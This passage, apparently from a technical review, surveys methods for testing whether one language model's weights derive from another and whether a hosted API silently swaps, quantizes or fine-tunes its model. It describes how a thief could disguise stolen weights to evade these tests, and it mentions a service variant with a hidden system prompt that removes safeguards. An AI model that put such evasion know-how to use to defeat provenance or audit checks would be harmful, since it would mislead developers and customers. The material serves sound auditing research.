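In other words, reordering the units and then training gives the same result as training and then reordering.

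Together, these assumptions mean that the training process was exactly as likely to produce each reordered copy as the original. If the suspect is independent of the reference model, the original's similarity is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the $T + 1$ similarities, provided that ties are broken at random. When $T = 99$, the p-value is 0.01 or less in exactly 1% of such cases.

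Standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam satisfy the second assumption, because they apply the same update rule to every unit. A method that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would violate it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs a slightly more general version of the theorem, in which the two sides of the equation only need to have the same probability distribution.

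The theorem assumes nothing about how the suspect model was made, so a developer can trust the false-alarm rate without trusting whoever supplied the model. But a thief can still make the test miss a copy by reordering the copy's hidden units after fine-tuning it. Unit 1 of the reference then no longer corresponds to unit 1 of the copy, and the original order fits no better than a random one. The p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the test has almost no power.

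### Why the same distance works after calibration

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the L2 distance between weights is an unreliable sign of shared origin, because some related models are farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues later found that the same distance separated related from unrelated models once they converted it to a p-value with a permutation test, which they suggest in effect standardizes the distances.

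Suppose, for example, that the reference model's weights have norm 1, and that long fine-tuning has moved a descendant's weights a distance of 1.2 at right angles to the original weights. Suppose also that an unrelated model's weights have norm 0.5 and are roughly at right angles to the reference's, as unrelated weights in a large network usually are. The unrelated model's distance from the reference is then about $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$, so by raw distance it looks more closely related to the reference than the descendant does.

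Reordering the reference's units keeps its norm the same but removes most of its overlap with the descendant. The descendant's norm is $\sqrt{1 + 1.44} \approx 1.56$, so the reordered copies lie about $\sqrt{1 + 2.44} \approx 1.85$ away from it. The original reference lies only 1.2 away, far closer than chance would produce. Both the original and the reordered copies lie about 1.12 from the unrelated model, so that distance gives no evidence of shared origin.

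### A faster test and its results on 21 models

Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million distance calculations. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by aligning the models and testing whether the alignment is more orderly than chance would produce. For each feed-forward layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of each unit in one model and each unit in the other, then solve the assignment problem to match the units one to one. If the models are unrelated, the resulting permutation $\pi$ is completely random. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most units match the unit with the same number.

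They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^h (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)},$$

which is 1 if every unit matches its namesake and close to 0 for a random permutation. The distribution of $r$ for random permutations is known, so each layer gives a p-value from a single matching. The layers can be reordered separately, which makes their p-values independent under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's method combines them into one for the whole model. A variant matches the units' activations, the values they compute on some set of inputs, instead of their weights.

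Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which has 32 feed-forward layers. The models descend from six separate training runs, so the researchers knew that 69 of the 210 pairs shared an origin and 141 did not. For the related pairs, the L2 test gave its minimum p-value of 0.01, and both matching tests gave values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent at full precision. P-values for the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

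They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. The table compares Llama-2-7B with eight of the other models. A less negative logarithm means the outputs are farther apart.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Shared origin? | Logarithm of output divergence | p-value from L2 distance | p-value from matching weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-7b (the first Llama) | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
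| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Vicuna-7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Orca-2-7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

No threshold on output divergence separates the models related to Llama 2 from the unrelated ones. The model in the table with the smallest divergence from Llama 2 is unrelated to it, while CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code, diverges more than the unrelated models llama-7b and Amber. Comparing weights still showed that Llemma was derived from Llama 2, although Llemma had trained on 750 billion more tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

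Unrelated models from different companies differ in their data and methods as well as their starting weights, which might make them too easy to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same recipe and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two models at four points, up to 18 billion tokens into training. The tests' p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, with no sign that similar training alone makes weights look related. At every point, the two models' outputs were closer to each other than Llama-2-7B's outputs were to those of its descendant Vicuna v1.5.

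### Matching activations after a disguise

To detect a stolen model whose units have been reordered, the tester needs a relationship within the copy that reordering preserves. The two branches of a SwiGLU feed-forward layer, which Zhu and colleagues call gate and up, provide one. Moving a unit in only one branch would generally change the output, so anyone reordering the layer has to reorder both branches in the same way.

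The activation-matching test uses this constraint. The tester runs the same text through both models and records the values each unit produces in the gate and up branches. Matching the gate values gives one permutation between the models' units, and matching the up values gives another. In a reordered copy, both matchings should recover the thief's reordering, whatever it was, and therefore agree. Spearman's correlation between the two permutations, combined across the layers as before, gives a number between 0 and 1.

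This number isn't a guaranteed p-value, because both branches could produce the same match if two unrelated models happen to learn similar units. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the test on the 141 unrelated pairs, using text from Wikipedia, and found values spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1. Every related pair scored below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$.

The 141 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 21 models. With six original training runs, there are only 15 combinations of unrelated ancestors. Even 141 independent pairs would provide little information about how often unrelated models score below 0.001, so a result of $10^{-300}$ shouldn't be read as a literal probability. The separation is so wide, though, that the exact threshold hardly matters for models like these.

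The activation-matching test also detected shared origin when the weights had been deliberately disguised. Zhu and colleagues applied their rotation to Llama-2-7B and two of its descendants. The tests with exact p-values no longer detected the relationship, giving values between 0.24 and 0.86, but the activation-matching test still gave p-values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for all three models.

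They then simulated a thief who retrains parts of the model. In Vicuna v1.5, they replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. The test compared each new layer with the corresponding layer of Llama-2-7B. It gave values below $10^{-170}$ for 31 of the 32 layers. The exception was layer 31, at about $10^{-26}$, where the new layer's outputs matched the old layer's very poorly.

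None of the weights in the new layers came from Llama 2, so this result complicates the definition of shared origin. The test evidently responds to how a layer transforms its inputs as well as to inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues use this to test older models without two-branch layers, by training a two-branch layer to imitate a layer from each model and comparing the imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored $3 \times 10^{-61}$, while GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT, which OpenAI trained separately, scored 0.36.

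Because the test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, it also works on models of different sizes, such as the smaller Llama 3.2 models that Meta cut down from Llama 3.1. The test doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### Centred residual signatures

The activation-matching test requires running both models. Thakur and Khoury developed a score that needs only the weights. It uses the product of neighbouring matrices, $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. A layer of a transformer or similar network adds its output to the residual stream, so its input and output both have the stream's width $d$. $M$ is therefore square, and its diagonal entries connect each coordinate of the stream with itself.

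In trained networks of this kind, $M$ tends to have an unusually large trace, positive or negative. Thakur and Khoury found this in networks with the residual connection but not in otherwise similar networks without it. The large trace makes unrelated models look slightly alike, and a test based on it alone ranked related and unrelated pairs no better than guessing. They therefore subtract it:

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

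where $I$ is the identity matrix. They compute the cosine similarity between the $R$ matrices of every layer in one model and every layer in the other, match the layers with the Hungarian algorithm, and average the similarities of the matched layers. They call $R$, scaled to length 1, a centred residual signature. Subtracting the trace reduced the average similarity between independent small language models from 0.027 to 0.0015, although the uncentred score had already separated related pairs from unrelated ones perfectly.

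The tests of the score used two sets of small networks with known histories. One contained 52 pairs of networks with 16 layers of width 48, trained on artificial regression tasks. The other contained 45 pairs of language models with the GPT-2 design and about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Each related pair consisted of an original network and a modified version of it. The modification was fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or, depending on the set, adding random noise or a small low-rank update to the weights. The unrelated pairs included networks trained from different starting weights and distilled students.

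Thakur and Khoury reported each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then disguised the related models without changing the functions they compute, by reordering hidden units or by multiplying each unit's incoming weights by a random factor between 0.1 and 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor.

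| Method | Regression: no disguise | Regression: reordered | Regression: rescaled | Regression: both | Language: no disguise | Language: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius distance, with layers matched | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
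| Distance between singular values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

When the weights were not disguised, cosine similarity and Frobenius distance ranked every pair correctly, so the new score had no advantage. An AUROC of 0 after rescaling means every related pair looked less alike than every unrelated pair. For the language models, cosine similarity still ranked the reordered copies correctly, but its margin between related and unrelated pairs shrank from about 31 standard deviations to 0.8. These models have no rescaling test because their activation function, GELU, doesn't allow rescaling.

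In the table, the margin that Thakur and Khoury report for cosine similarity is exactly the same before and after rescaling. This is puzzling because multiplying units by different factors normally changes the cosine similarity between two full lists of weights, as it did in the two-unit network.

A version of the *Git Re-Basin* alignment method that also corrects for scale did as well as the new score, with an AUROC of 1 under every disguise. It took 388 milliseconds for each pair of small language models, compared with 5 milliseconds for the signature. The extra time matters mainly when screening thousands of models rather than investigating one.

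### Distilled students

Distillation is a good test of whether a method detects inherited weights or just similar behaviour. In the language-model experiment, the scores were:

| Relation to the original | Number of pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Low-rank update merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
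| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The students' scores were indistinguishable from those of independently trained models, as expected if the score measures inherited weights. But there were only three students, and they did not imitate their teacher very closely. They chose the same top token as their teacher 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. A closer imitation would be a harder test. It might matter because imitating individual layers was enough to trigger the activation-matching test in the experiment with Vicuna's retrained layers, though a student that copies only the final outputs has much more freedom in how it computes them.

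### How far the signature results extend

The models in both benchmarks are tiny by current standards, and few of them are independent. The language-model results come from three test originals, each compared with seven others. Thakur and Khoury also tried the score on full-sized public models. Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with CodeLlama, while seven unrelated models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004 in absolute value. The separation is clear even for CodeLlama, whose outputs differed from Llama-2-7B's more than those of some unrelated models did. But under their rule, a comparison with seven unrelated models can't give a p-value below $1/8$.

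They also reordered the feed-forward units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The signature score changed by less than $10^{-7}$ in each case, while cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

The score is more vulnerable to changes in the residual stream. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the stream by $Q$, which turns $M$ into $QMQ^\top$, destroys the similarity. The construction of Zhu and colleagues shows that such a rotation can preserve the model's function if the thief adjusts the matrices that follow, contrary to Thakur and Khoury's argument that the learned scales in normalization layers rule this out for common models. Reordering the stream's coordinates can also preserve the function, and it should bring the score close to zero because it moves the entries of $M$ to new positions. Thakur and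 Khoury tested neither rotation nor reordering. A tester could probably undo the reordering by matching the columns of the two embedding matrices, but a rotation would be harder to undo reliably.

A thief who accepts slightly worse performance could also train the stolen network to lower its score. Thakur and Khoury did this with gradient descent on a small 24-layer network, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. The score fell to 0.083, the level of an unrelated network, and the network's error rose by 1.5%. They didn't try this on a language model.

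### Signatures from spectra

Zhang and colleagues use a different invariant, based on the spectrum of each weight matrix. They compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the factors by which $W$ stretches vectors along its main directions. They then summarize the larger half of the eigenvalues in one number,

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)}, \qquad k = \frac n2,$$

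which is small when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Reordering or rotating the rows or columns of $W$ leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves their ratios unchanged. Multiplying different units by different factors does change the ratios, and Zhang and colleagues tested only a common factor for each matrix.

A model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices in each has a signature of 224 numbers. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues check whether $\alpha$ rises and falls through the layers in the same pattern, using Spearman's correlation for each type of matrix and averaging the results. They assigned each of 128 public models, derived from eight base models, to the base with the most similar signature, and were right in 126 cases (98.4%).

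That task is easier than deciding whether two models are related at all, because the right answer was always one of the eight. The similarity scores of related and unrelated models overlap. Llama-2-7B scored 0.92 with the unrelated llama-7b, but only 0.89 with a version of itself with half its weights removed. A model made by merging the weights of three others scored only 0.80 to 0.87 with its sources, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag llama-7b. Reducing 7 billion weights to 224 numbers evidently loses some of the detail that distinguishes one training run from another. But the signatures take little space to store and little time to compare, so they could pick out likely relatives in a large collection for a more exact test.

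GhostSpec, another recent method based on spectra, did worse in the same comparison. Its similarity scores with Llama-2-7B were 0.94 for llama-7b and 0.89 for a Qwen model, both unrelated to Llama-2-7B, but only 0.80 for a Chinese-language descendant.

Comparing the models' internal activity instead of their weights produced different errors. REEF, which does this on a fixed set of prompts, gave low scores, between 0.13 and 0.18, to all six unrelated models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but it also gave 0.14 to one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. *FNF* (2026) reports that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of similarity between internal activations, made the opposite error, giving high scores to clearly unrelated models. CKA also failed to identify the origin of Solar-10.7B, whose makers built it by extending Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers.

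The fingerprint that *FNF* proposes did identify Solar's origin. It also gave a score of 0.58 to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper interprets as a sign of shared lineage. This middling score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the newer model inherited any weights, since two models from the same company may resemble each other just because the company trained them in similar ways.

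## Experiments on detecting a changed model from its outputs

Customers of a hosted model can't read its weights, so they can't use alignment or invariants. They can only send inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model or with the service's earlier outputs. They can detect a change only with inputs whose outputs it affects, so the first researchers to work on this problem focused on finding such inputs.

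### Inputs chosen for their sensitivity

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, studied image classifiers that return only a label. They looked for images, called markers, whose labels would probably change if anyone altered the model. If an alteration changes each marker's label independently with probability 0.01, a 99% chance of detecting it requires 459 markers, compared with 7 if the probability is 0.5.

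One of their methods alters ordinary images slightly until they lie next to a boundary between two labels, where a small shift of the boundary can change the label. When they compressed, quantized or fine-tuned classifiers of handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label in each case, compared with up to 79% of the images near a boundary. Images made of random black and white pixels also worked well, probably because people who modify a classifier try to preserve its labels for real images but not for noise.

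Some changes still went undetected. When Le Merrer and Trédan set the smallest weights of one classifier to zero, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed weights was positive, but accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.49%. When they raised the cut-off slightly, the accuracy changed, but none of their 100 markers changed label.

Also in 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, used the gradient directly. They adjusted natural images, within a small limit, to maximize

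$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights $W$ of the last layer. An inactive unit hides changes to the weights connected to it, so they then picked a set of images that together activated as many units as possible. Comparing only the top label, one such image missed a hidden trigger in a face-recognition model 5.9% of the time, and three images missed it less than 0.01% of the time. Compression was harder to detect: one image missed it 49% of the time and eight images 0.04%.

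He and colleagues could guarantee that their method would raise no false alarms only because they assumed, as Le Merrer and Trédan did, that an unmodified model always returns the same label for the same image. Hosted language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the model was modified. Newer tests therefore compare distributions of answers.

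### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two collections of text could have come from the same model. In their main experiments, the test works as follows:

1. Take 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and ask the model to continue each one.
2. Collect 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens from the service, about 10 for each prompt, and the same number from the reference model.
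3. For each pair of continuations $y$ and $y'$ of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. This count, $k(y, y')$, is a string kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference model's distribution $P$ and the service's distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')].$$

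The first two terms are the average similarities within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the tester can repeatedly compare the reference model with itself or shuffle the two collections together.

Suppose each continuation is a single token and only two tokens are possible. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Two answers from the first model agree with probability $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$, two from the second agree with probability $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, and one from each agree with probability $0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$. The MMD is $0.58 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.54 = 0.02$.

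Counting matches position by position works better on small samples than looking for identical texts, because 10 long continuations may contain no duplicates. But it ignores which words occur together. For example, one model might write only "red apple" and "green pear", and another only "red pear" and "green apple", each half the time. The models never give the same answer, but the MMD is zero because both use each word equally often in each position.

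Gao and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, setting the false-alarm rate at 5%. They compared each original with quantized versions and with a watermarked version, which favours certain tokens so that its maker can later recognize its text. The median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from FP32 to FP16.

The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. It did so even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester doesn't necessarily need to know what the new training was about. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. For these swaps they compared characters, because different models divide text into different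 tokens. Many services also return only text, and the test had less power to detect quantization and watermarking when it compared characters instead of tokens.

### Ranking answers against a local copy

The equality test treats both models as black boxes, but a tester who runs the reference model locally can also see the probabilities it gives to any text. The rank-based uniformity test uses these probabilities. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who developed the weight tests, apply it in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They send the service 100 different prompts, once each, then generate 100 answers to each prompt on the local copy.

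To score how unusual an answer's tokens are, the local model orders all possible next tokens from most to least probable at each step, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' positions. For prompt $i$, let $r_i$ be the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers, so the $r_i$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A service whose answers are unusual too often would have too many values near 1.

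The test sorts the $n$ values and measures how far they are from even spacing with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Most of the computation runs on the tester's own machine, and each paid request uses a new prompt. The prompts can be ordinary messages, and Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT.

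### Quantization and partial substitution

A company can save money by sending some of its requests to a cheaper model. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by replacing a share $q$ of a model's answers with answers from a quantized version. They averaged each test's power over values of $q$ from 0 to 1. Both tests used 100 requests and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a test that couldn't detect the change would have an average power of about 0.05.

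| Model and its substitute | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test was useful for detecting 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Both did much better when the altered service had a hidden system prompt intended to remove its safeguards, with the rank-based test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 and the equality test between 0.75 and 0.82.

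Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also got poor results from the equality test. On quantized versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%, even when every answer came from the quantized version. The test did better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version.

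Gao and colleagues had found that the test had high power to detect 8-bit quantization, using the same kind of prompts and the same temperature as Cai and colleagues. Gao and colleagues obtained the null distribution by drawing extra samples from the reference model, while Cai and colleagues shuffled the existing samples, which can reduce power. This difference doesn't obviously explain such a large gap, since Gao and colleagues report the same trends with shuffling. Until the gap is explained, it is safer to measure the test's power on a quantized copy of the model in question than to rely on the median of 77.4%.

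Cai and colleagues also tried simpler methods. They trained text classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 examples per version, but all the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had earlier been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They usually named their family and developer, but correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or quantization.

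Benchmark scores changed little and did not always fall. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, with 33.2% compared with the original's 29.6%.

Papers on two newer methods report better results. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service. It uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where some answers are consistently right and others consistently wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

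*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses partial substitution, in which only some of a service's answers come from another model. It scores the answers on a local copy of the expected model and allows for differences in temperature. It examines the extremes of the score distribution instead of the average, because a few substituted answers may barely move the average but still stand out individually. The test detected substitution of 10% of the answers using a few hundred requests.

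### Log-probabilities and the TinyChange benchmark

Text is an inefficient way to learn about probabilities, because each token is a single draw from a whole distribution. Log-probability tracking avoids this on services that return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from request to request, even when nobody has changed the model, so they average them over $N$ requests and compare the averages from two periods or two services:

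$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$, and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of different tokens in the responses. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest log-probability in that list. They then get a p-value by shuffling the responses, as described earlier.

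To compare tests on small changes, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of each model, and they applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 variants. The alterations range from barely noticeable to drastic:

- fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, either fully or with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights;
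- setting between 0.1% and 100% of the weights to zero, choosing either the smallest or random ones; and
- adding random noise to every weight.

They compared their method with the equality test and with a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The algebra test measures how often each model gets each question right and averages the differences. Each comparison used 10 responses per prompt from each model. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

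| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Equality test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for collecting one response per prompt every hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. At that rate, gathering enough responses for a new comparison takes ten hours. Log-probability tracking costs over 2,000 times less than the algebra questions, but their confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that tracking is more accurate overall.

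The good result for algebra is consistent with the small changes in benchmark scores that Cai and colleagues found, because the algebra test compares the models question by question. Improvements on some questions therefore can't cancel out losses on others, the way they can in a total score.

The methods differed more on the smallest changes. If good detection means an AUROC of at least 0.9, the equality test needed half the weights to be zero, the algebra questions needed a sixteenth, and log-probability tracking needed about a thousandth or less. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Longer prompts improved its AUROC by only about 0.01, which suggests that most of these changes affect the model's probabilities on almost every input. TinyChange doesn't include a change that affects only inputs with a hidden trigger, and the prompt "x" would be unlikely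 to reveal one.

### Why LoRA fine-tuning is hard to detect

All three methods did badly on LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues explain this by the size of the weight changes, which they measured for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Training steps | L2 distance after LoRA | L2 distance after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 16 | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
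| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the low rank of the update, which was 8 in their experiments. The closest rank-8 approximation to a matrix keeps only its eight largest singular values, but for a matrix with 1,000 singular values, this reduces the norm by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1000/8} \approx 11$. After one step, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because one of the two thin matrices that LoRA multiplies to form the update usually starts at zero, so early steps change the product very little. The LoRA runs also changed only the attention layers.

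Larger LoRA updates are not especially hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models with LoRA of rank 64, using a learning rate 100 times higher than in TinyChange, and their rank-based test detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples. A tester therefore can't conclude much from TinyChange about LoRA in general, but should expect to miss a light LoRA update.

### Watching prompts with tied tokens

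Border-input tracking is meant to detect the same small changes without log-probabilities. It relies on the result that, at low temperature, a prompt is extremely sensitive to changes in the weights when its top two tokens are tied. To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send many very short ones, three times each, at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They choose five of these and record 50 answers to each as a reference. To check the service later, they send each prompt three more times and look at the first token of each answer.

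The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. But if an unchanged model has two equally likely tokens, three new answers will all be the same with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 1/4$, so this rule would often raise false alarms. With ten new answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. Another solution is to use several prompts. With three new answers to each of five prompts, the answers to every prompt would be unanimous by chance only about once in a thousand checks. Chauvin and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and averaged it over the five prompts.

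They tested border-input tracking on nine models, using a version of TinyChange that included even smaller changes. It achieved an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, the equality test at temperature zero, achieved 0.61 at a similar cost, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year. They therefore claim that border-input tracking costs one thirtieth as much as the alternatives. It detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

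Finding the prompts is usually easy. In the laboratory tests, 0.5% to 6% of prompts gave more than one answer, depending on the model. Chauvin and colleagues also tried prompts on 131 commercial services. They found at least one such prompt in the first 1,000 for 73% of the services, and in the first 2,000 for 76%. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first token the model produces.

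The search works partly because hosted models are not fully deterministic. *MarginGate* (2026) found that when a change in the batch alters a token under greedy decoding, it usually does so at a near-tie between tokens. Border-input tracking selects prompts that produce such near-ties. If a service were fully deterministic, it would always give the same answer to a given prompt and the search would find nothing, but a tester could compare answers exactly instead.

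*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that border-input tracking, like any comparison with past answers, can't show which model the service was running at the start.

### Repeating the random choices

Much of the variation in a language model's text comes from deliberate random sampling. If the tester knows the random numbers, this source of variation disappears. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that most serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the largest total:

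$$\hat t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. A number called the seed determines all the noise. If the provider and the tester use the same seed, they should choose the same token unless their logits differ.

The tester feeds the service's complete answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. This is faster than generating the text again. If the service returned token $t^*$ where the trusted copy would have chosen $\hat t$, the score for that position is

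$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The score is zero when the tokens agree. Suppose that at temperature 1 the copy gives two tokens logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed adds noise of 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the copy chooses the second token. If the service returned the first token, the score is 2.7 − 2.3 = 0.4. Rounding differences should cause only small scores, while a wrong model or seed often causes larger ones. The test limits very large scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with results from setups known to be honest.

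Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens with each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of the tokens matched between honest setups. The test separated 4-bit quantization from honest operation with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A smaller change, storing the cache of attention keys and values for earlier tokens in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect reliably in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Smaller changes need more text because most tokens still match exactly, and matching tokens add nothing to the score.

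If the provider doesn't share seeds, the tester can measure how improbable the returned tokens are according to the trusted copy. For some changes, including quantization, this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples. The tester can also use temperature zero, which removes the noise term and lets customers apply the same test to any open model.

A version called Activation-DiFR requires the provider to also send a compressed copy of the network's hidden activations with the text. It can detect 4-bit quantization from only two tokens, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen tokens are the same. However, it can't show that the provider sampled the text properly. The provider could have obtained the text some other way and then run the correct model over it to produce matching activations.

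### What each method needs

| Method | What the service has to return | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Equality test | Text | Samples from a reference model, or earlier samples from the service |
| Rank-based test | Text | A local copy of the model |
| KBF | Text | The developer's official service |
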